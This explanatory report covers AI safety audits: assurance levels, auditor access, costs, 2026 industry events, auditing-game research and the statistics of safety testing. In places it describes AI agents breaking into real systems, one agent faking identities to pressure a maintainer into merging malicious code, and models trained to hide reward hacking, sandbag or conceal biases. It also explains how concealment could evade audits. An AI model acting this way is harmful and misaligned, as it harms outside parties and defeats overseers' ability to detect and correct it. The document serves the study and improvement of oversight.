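# Thoroughness, cost and speed in AI safety audits

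## What an AI safety audit is and who asks for one

In an AI safety audit, auditors from outside the developer examine an AI system, or the company that develops it, against safety claims, standards or law, and state a conclusion. They may work for a nonprofit research group, a security-testing company, an accounting firm or a government body. Most proposals concern "frontier" AI, a term that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses for general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best in existence.

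Audits differ greatly in depth. In the shallowest, an auditor spends a few weeks sending requests to a model and reading its responses. In the deepest, teams spend years with access to the model's internals, the company's records and its staff. Deeper audits can find faults, and even deceptions, that shallow ones would miss, but they cost more and take longer. Developers release new models every few weeks, so a slow auditor may report on a system that customers no longer use.

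### Audits, evaluations and compliance checks

An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what a model can do or tends to do. A common one in computer security is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score is useful to an auditor, who also has to establish whether the exercises measure the skills of a real attacker or a knack for puzzles, whether the tested model is the one that customers get, and whether anyone at the company acted on the result. Evaluations are only one source of evidence for answering these questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, lists the first question among the points for outside reviewers to check.

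Developers also run their own evaluations, and their staff know the systems better than any outsider could. But Brundage and colleagues think these evaluations suffer because close-knit teams share blind spots and because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it. Safety teams come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date.

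An auditor checks a developer's claims, either by examining how the developer reached them or by testing the model with different methods. Developers also bring in outside experts to help with their own testing, which the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might design tests for the developer's team to use. That specialist is in effect extra staff, and their involvement alone does not make the testing an audit.

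A compliance check is narrower than an audit. The inspector establishes only whether a company has done what a rule requires. For frontier AI, that can be fairly little, since Brundage and colleagues read existing laws as generally requiring companies to have safety policies but making few demands on what the policies contain. An audit may include a compliance check, but the auditor also looks at whether the policy works and whether staff follow it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for the assessor to win support for deeper changes.

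An audit gives readers assurance, which is the confidence they can justifiably place in its conclusion. Assurance depends on the evidence and on how much the auditor had to take on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, from a few weeks' work with limited access to continuous checking that could catch deliberate deception.

An audit's scope is the systems, company practices and risks it examines. An auditor can be thorough within a scope that leaves out what matters most. Suppose a company's public chatbot has sound safeguards, but the company's engineers use an unreleased model with wider permissions and weaker controls. If an auditor examines only the chatbot and correctly reports that its safeguards are sound, a reader who takes that finding as a verdict on the whole company makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

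### One audit from start to finish

The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". To check this claim, an auditor must first define how much help is "meaningful" and whether the person being helped is a trained biologist or a beginner. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, so that nobody can change the criteria afterwards. This stage requires little besides experts' time.

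The contract then sets the scope. The audit may cover only the version the developer is about to release, or earlier versions and internal tools as well. It may also cover the filters around the model and the people who decide on release. The scope determines much of the bill, because each addition needs its own access, tests and specialists. Auditors want room to widen the scope later, since some problems come to light only once the work has begun.

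Next the auditor needs access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. To find the worst the model could do, the auditor needs a version without safeguards and, for some questions, access to the model's internals. Developers regard all of this as sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive only the minimum access they need and should first show that they can protect it, which may mean using monitored laptops or a room on the company's premises. Developers and assessors have so far mostly worked under individual, confidential contracts, so negotiation and security arrangements take time before testing begins.

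Costs rise quickly in the testing stage. The lightest option is to review the developer's methods. A biologist, for example, checks whether the questions put to the model cover the hard steps of making a weapon or only general microbiology. To find mistakes in how the tests were run, auditors have to rerun them, which takes computing power, and they usually repeat only the tests whose results look surprising, bear heavily on safety or lie close to a danger threshold. Auditors can also attack the model's safeguards with their own methods. That work is largely manual and slow, and few people have both the necessary knowledge of biology and the skill to draw out what a model can do.

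Auditors interview staff at the same stage. Documents show a company's policy, and staff can explain what happens in practice. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko spoke to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that access to people comes first.

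The auditor then has to decide what the evidence supports. If three weeks of effort drew no dangerous help out of the model, that supports the developer's claim only for about that much effort. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning. A careful auditor also states which model version and safeguards the conclusion covers, because developers keep changing both.

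The audit ends with a report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that it state the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommended fixes. The company gets a chance to correct factual errors before its board receives the full text and the public receives a summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair. Disputes over redactions also take time at this stage.

### Who wants an audit, and for what

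Developers have commercial reasons to agree to audits. An auditor may find a fault before it causes a public accident, and a good report can reassure a hospital or ministry that hesitates to buy. The report may also help in court. But developers want to protect their secrets and meet their release dates.

Corporate customers mostly lack the expertise to examine a frontier model. A shared audit spares each of them its own investigation and, if harm follows, helps them show that they took reasonable care. Insurers want figures, because they have so little information that some exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues expect standardized audit results to let insurers distinguish careful developers from careless ones and set terms accordingly.

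Governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists to examine AI systems themselves, which is one reason legislators have turned to outside auditors. Roughly three in four Californians said in a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey that the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But the public may expect too much of an audit, as it has in finance, where people have long believed that a clean audit rules out fraud even though auditors have a more modest mandate. Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers who find a problem cannot change how a company behaves unless other tools back them up.

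Auditors have demands too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations, calls for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, full editorial control, and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. Funding is a sensitive issue because an auditor usually hopes for another contract. Jefferson Public Radio reports that evaluators have told California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan they are cautious so that the companies will admit them again.

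No single audit will suit everyone on this list. A business choosing between two chatbots may need only a modest check. A government that relies on an audit to make sure a company it distrusts keeps its promises needs far stronger proof, so a single standard would be too weak for the government or too burdensome for the business.

### Depth, price and speed

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous examination with specialized technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. A developer with a fixed launch date cannot get the deeper audit in the shorter time just by paying more. Adding auditors helps up to a point, but qualified people are scarce, and Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Some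 of the work also cannot be sped up, such as observing a company's decisions over six months.

The usual way to make an audit cheaper and faster is to narrow its scope. This appeals to both sides because the auditor can still examine what remains thoroughly. Most outside assessments are already narrow. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that assessors concentrated on technical systems, often on the model alone, and seldom examined safeguards or how the company manages risk. A narrower audit supports narrower conclusions, but readers can easily overlook this because a report on one model may sound as confident as a report on a whole company. Brundage and colleagues also warn that narrow scopes can let a company formally meet a commitment while critical risks go unexamined.

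### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Other agents under test attacked business and government websites that year. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These incidents matter for the design of audits because an auditor whose scope covered only released products would have had no reason to examine agents still under test.

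Pledges followed in September. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow the improvement of their models and proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm the slowdown. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings, though the company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, dated September 18, also links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as similar calls.

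By November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organizations, and ITPro describes the task of each. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what it should) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to supplementation than to an audit.

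Critics saw a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. Both accounts can be accurate, because OpenAI has offered deep access to a few narrow fields, while Altman had promised something like an employee's view of the company.

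### The missing standard

No agreed standard yet defines what a rigorous AI audit contains, so neither side can settle that dispute by pointing to a rule. In its own defense, OpenAI told NPR that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. The Frontier Model Forum had noted in 2025 that assessors design their studies so differently that their results are difficult to compare.

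A few evaluators have begun to use a standard called AEF-1. It covers the terms on which they work, such as their access, their independence and any limits on publication, but leaves the choice of methods to them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit.

Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have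 settled those standards.

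## Levels of assurance and what each one can detect

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, which differ in how much they check for themselves. In a review, which gives limited assurance, an accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that are inconsistent with one another or with earlier years, then reports finding nothing to suggest a material error in the accounts. In a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, the accountant also tests individual transactions, asks banks to confirm balances and attends the counting of stock, then states a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is high but not certain, because auditors work from samples and managers who forge documents together can fool a careful auditor.

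Brundage and colleagues adapt this practice to AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call AAL-1 "limited assurance" and concede that such a light engagement would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other industries. They include it because it gives outsiders better evidence than a developer's own assessment. For the top of the scale, they draw on arms control rather than accounting. Arms control inspectors have to satisfy a government that another government it suspects of cheating has kept its word.

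### What auditors get to see

Black-box access, which doesn't reveal a model's inner workings, comes in several forms. An ordinary customer sees finished answers from a product with all its filters on. An auditor at AAL-1 would typically also see the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and its logits (the numerical scores it uses to pick each next word). The auditor could also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests.

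Gray-box access adds some internal information. White-box access lets auditors inspect the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Auditors may also get permission to train the model further. Access to the company is separate, so an auditor may have full access to a model's weights and still know nothing about who approved its release.

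Few outsiders get deep access to the models they audit. In the survey of practice by Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only black-box access. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes the same situation for outside auditors who test models before release. Competition is one reason. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), companies have become more restrictive about their data and model designs to protect their commercial advantage, which makes black-box methods more attractive to auditors. The same paper adds that outside researchers and users often observe behavior that never appears in controlled tests, so even a company's own staff, who have the deepest access, lack a complete view.

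### The four levels

The table outlines the scheme. Auditors at each level also have all the access given at the lower levels. The last row gives the estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
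| **Access to systems** | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed accounts of computing power | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspection of deployed settings |
| **Access to the company** | Written statements, organization chart, some key staff | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Full access for several separate teams; inspections at short notice |
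| **Main methods** | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards | Rerunning some of the company's tests; extensive attacks; searches for hidden abilities | Automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; attacks on the monitoring tools themselves |
| **Readiness** | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

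At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This wording, like that of an accountant's review, means that the auditor looked and found nothing. Such an audit can detect dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, such as writing working attack code. It can also detect basic failures in safeguards and obvious contradictions between a company's policies and its other documents. But the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. If a written procedure requires a committee to approve each release, the auditor can confirm that the procedure exists, but not that the committee ever met. The auditor may also miss abilities that take skill to draw out and anything the company deliberately hides.

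AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They might report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure for one model. By rerunning a sample of tests, they can catch a company that published only its favorable results. They use interviews and decision records to find negligence and departures from policy. They also verify most or all of the company's safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a second system that the company never mentions.

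At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to leave it out. Auditors rely heavily on compute accounting, which tracks where the company's computing power goes. A major training run uses so much computing power that a hidden run should leave a gap in the accounts. Auditors could then state that they see all major training runs and that the accounts show no undisclosed run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues expect this level to expose most concealment. It could still fail if someone tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips, or if several parties colluded, so they think a very skeptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

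AAL-4 is for that outsider. Auditors assume that the company has ample resources and will use any opening to cheat. They would need chips and cryptographic logs that prove what the machines have been running. They would also take some hardware apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn bounties for reporting undeclared computing power. Auditors could then conclude that the company has kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They could find fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model without its safeguards. The company might still escape detection through an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" confirmation and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

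An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can therefore find mistakes but is less likely to find fraud. The levels that address fraud, AAL-3 and AAL-4, do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult with present methods and AAL-4 as infeasible, and the dates they give for reaching both depend on large investments starting soon. AAL-2 also depended on better ways to protect trade secrets and on agreed methods. The date they gave for AAL-2 has passed, and no published audit appears to have claimed that level.

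### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the whole

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error.

The earlier example of a sound public chatbot and a loosely controlled internal model illustrates what they call portfolio blindness. Developers also run previews for business partners and versions adapted for a single customer, such as a government agency. Any of these may have weaker safeguards than the model the auditor examined.

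Configuration drift can make an audit finding out of date even though the model itself has not changed. If an auditor tests a model behind a strict filter, and a week later the company relaxes the filter or connects the model to a new tool, the finding no longer describes the product.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. For example, a model may refuse to plan a break-in when a user asks for one directly, yet carry out each step when agent software presents the steps as separate tasks. An auditor who tests a model alone may also overestimate the risk, because a model with worrying tendencies may do little harm behind strong controls.

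The remaining error is a boundary mismatch in security, in which an auditor judges a company's security by its public service alone. The company may protect that service well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier developers have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft.

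An auditor at AAL-1 can rule out few of these errors. Testing the model with its filters on and off helps the auditor avoid mistaking the bare model for the whole product, but the audit covers only one system at one time. At AAL-2, auditors use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, which rules out some configuration drift. They also examine more of the safeguards around the model and can spot basic security failures. Portfolio blindness remains possible wherever they took no sample. It largely disappears at AAL-3, where auditors can examine every system, including the servers behind the public service. Certificates at this level also lapse automatically after a material change. Brundage and colleagues expect few of these errors to remain likely at AAL-4.

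A drawback of wider scope is noisier test results. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and a co-author of the scheme, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from a single model to a full system and then to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that results are hard to apply outside the settings where evaluators obtained them. An auditor who tests the whole system gets a noisier measurement of something closer to the real risk, whereas testing only the model may measure the wrong thing fairly precisely. Companies' records and staff interviews do not have this kind of noise, which is a reason for auditors of whole companies to rely on more than test scores.

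### The recommended levels and practice so far

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Leading developers might be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year built a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

They say that a higher level makes sense where a mistaken audit would do more harm or where a company has strong incentives to cut corners, but they do not say which systems need AAL-3 or AAL-4. Experts have also not agreed on how large a change in a model should invalidate an earlier finding, although certificates that lapse automatically would depend on such a threshold.

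The scheme appears to have drawn little published criticism, but it has weaknesses. Each level combines duration, access, scope and the auditor's independence, so an audit that is deep in one respect and shallow in another has no obvious place on the scale. Many of the paper's authors also have an interest in the outcome, because they work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, including Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, and deeper audits would bring these organizations more work. Three of them work at METR, and the paper names METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

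METR did similar work in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR used an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and other internal material. It judged the evidence generally clear, with room for more analysis in places.

A second review, in May, was more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development, and METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers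 to such questions. METR later updated its review to take account of changes Anthropic planned to make. The review shows that an auditor with modest access and no way to rule out deception can still find a serious weakness in a company's reasoning.

METR also ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16. The assessment's scope is wider than that of a typical AAL-1 audit, which covers a single system, but one month is well short of the longer engagement that AAL-2 calls for. The report's summary does not assign the assessment a level.

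More pilots may follow. Miles Brundage now leads AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier AI audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says it plans some trial audits but does not aim to become an auditor itself. Outside review remains optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

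### Whether deeper access finds more

The scheme assumes that auditors who see more will find more. Researchers have tested the technical part of this assumption with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the organizers know what the fault is, they can score the auditors.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the aim of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what its developers want, and trained it to conceal that aim. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, it is impossible to tell how much their success depended on access and how much on skill, and the game cannot be repeated with anyone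 who has learned the answer.

AI agents can play as often as researchers like, because each new copy starts without knowing the answer. When Anthropic had agents replay the same game in 2025, a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early guess and stopped looking elsewhere. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies two kinds of tool as key to winning, neither of which is available with black-box access: interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search tool for its training data. The researchers caution that they developed the agents on the same game they used to test them, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

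In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors more access partway through a game. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

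The auditing team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judging all three honest ones to be sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

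That score is poor, but permission to train the models was more useful than the score suggests. Training on a single correct worked example restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor could not treat a higher score as proof of concealment. This may not matter for many safety questions. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

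The game had only one auditing team, and its opponents trained the models specifically to fool evaluators. A dishonest developer might do the same, but AAL-2 auditors assume that developers don't. Taylor and colleagues note that sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to detect.

AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then audited them through ordinary chat and, in most set-ups, with one extra tool. It had 16 attempts at each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was correct.

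With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, a black-box one, raised the rate to 58%. A helper model writes many varied texts, and the target model continues them outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal what it conceals in conversation. Two related tools make the target write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%) or continue an answer whose first words the auditor has chosen (51.6%). Without the helper model, the three techniques did no better than chat alone.

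The white-box tools did worse than these. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Results also depended on the behavior. One group of models was skeptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 attempts on one of these models. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into readable features, raised that to eight, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, but making the models write the user's side of the conversation exposed the bias in nearly every attempt.

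The agent often failed to use evidence it had. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where that tool was available. Some tools also gave it false leads. In one case, internal features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue because the model cheated on coding tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A more capable agent or an experienced human might have followed the clue, so the weak white-box results reflect this auditor's ability as much as the value of the access.

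AuditBench shows how much auditors can gain from better black-box tools. It does not show that they can do without deep access, because none of its 13 set-ups included a search of the training data, one of the tools that had helped Anthropic's agents most. Cywiński and colleagues class methods such as having the model complete the user's turn as black-box, but describe the access these methods require as non-standard. An auditor at AAL-1 could ask for that access in the contract without seeing the weights.

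The agent found the hidden behavior of the most resistant AuditBench models in about 22% of attempts on average, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models had learned their behavior from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. At every level of assurance, even with white-box access, failing to find hidden aims in such a model is only weak evidence that it has none. Teams in the games had access only to models and could not interview staff, read decision records or check accounts of computing power, so the case for giving auditors that kind of access rests mainly on experience in other industries.

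## How many tests a safety claim needs

### The chance that every test misses

Audit reports often say that testing found no problem. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests and on how rare a problem would have to be for them all to miss it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in a fixed share p of uses, and each test is an independent random draw from the model's uses. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

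In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated this probability for test sets of several sizes. AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

| How often the fault appears | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 uses | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
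| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test set the size of AdvBench almost always exposes a fault that appears once in 100 uses, but usually misses one that appears once in 1,000.

In practice the auditor does not know p and has only the clean result, but can use the formula in reverse to find how high p could be before a clean result became surprising. By convention, that means a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overstates the bound for small samples. For zero events in 20 trials, *Refuse, Decompose,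 Refresh* (2026) gives an exact bound of 13.9%, where the rule gives 15%.

An auditor who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can therefore put the rate below about 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot show that. The auditor would need three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

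### Ten affected runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for AI agents to attack. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

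Ten in 122 is 8.2%. At that rate, ten runs would produce no cases 42.5% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 15% because of chance alone. Ten runs would produce no cases 66% of the time at the low end of that range and 20% of the time at the high end.

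The pooled rate also hides large differences between models. Of the ten affected runs, nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Runs | Affected runs | Rate | Chance that ten runs show nothing | Runs for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 75% | 104 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
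| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 42.5% | 36 |

Even the separate rates are rough, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Some faulty prompts also led agents to believe they could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It has since tightened internet access and added live monitoring, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The July rate is therefore weak evidence about its newer tests.

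Anthropic's figures show how much a rate depends on the set-up. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organization's systems. Those incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organization, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's. However, the two reviews counted different things. AISI included attempts to deceive people, while Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

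Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases, all from tests built by one outside partner (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Millions of clean transcripts from other tests would have revealed little about that partner's tests.

### Why real tests count for less

Test writers often write prompts in families, by rewording one request or filling in one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so an auditor learns less from ten versions than from ten unrelated prompts. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The effective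 sample size of the 3,000 tests is then about 880, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. Kaur cautions that this method is approximate, but any positive correlation weakens a clean result.

Auditors can also count the wrong thing. Kaur treats a hundred messages from an expert, each adapted to the last reply, as one trial. Running a hundred trials would mean starting over a hundred times. Kaur gives a related example from Anthropic's published results for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report omits how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers can therefore work out a rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which would better reflect what users receive.

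The formula is valid only if the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users. The test prompts may still resemble what attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Without some reason to think the tests resemble real use, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures may occur on kinds of input that the tests didn't cover.

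Attackers also search for failures. If a forbidden request succeeds 1% of the time, someone who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Once a method works, others can copy it, and the average failure rate across all users no longer reflects the danger well.

If the grader, often another AI model, misses half of the harmful answers, the auditor needs twice as many tests for the same bound. The value of p depends on how hard the testers try and whether the model recognizes the test.

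### Estimating failures that tests have not shown

The rule of three applies to a failure that the auditor has defined in advance. For kinds of failure nobody has thought of, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method statisticians use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a species they have not seen before. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If five kinds of failure each appear once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run brings a new kind is about 0.5%.

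A tester who recalculates this figure after every batch and stops when it looks low enough will tend to stop on a lucky streak. Li and colleagues derive an upper bound that holds however often the tester checks, so the tester can stop as soon as the bound falls below an agreed limit. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their method gave tighter bounds than simpler methods. It still requires test tasks that resemble real use, or that differ from it in known ways.

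In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures far rarer than their tests could show directly. Even when a model refuses a prompt nearly every time, there is still a small chance that it will comply. The researchers measure that chance for every prompt in a test set and take the ten highest values. On a suitable scale, these lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast of the chance for the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set.

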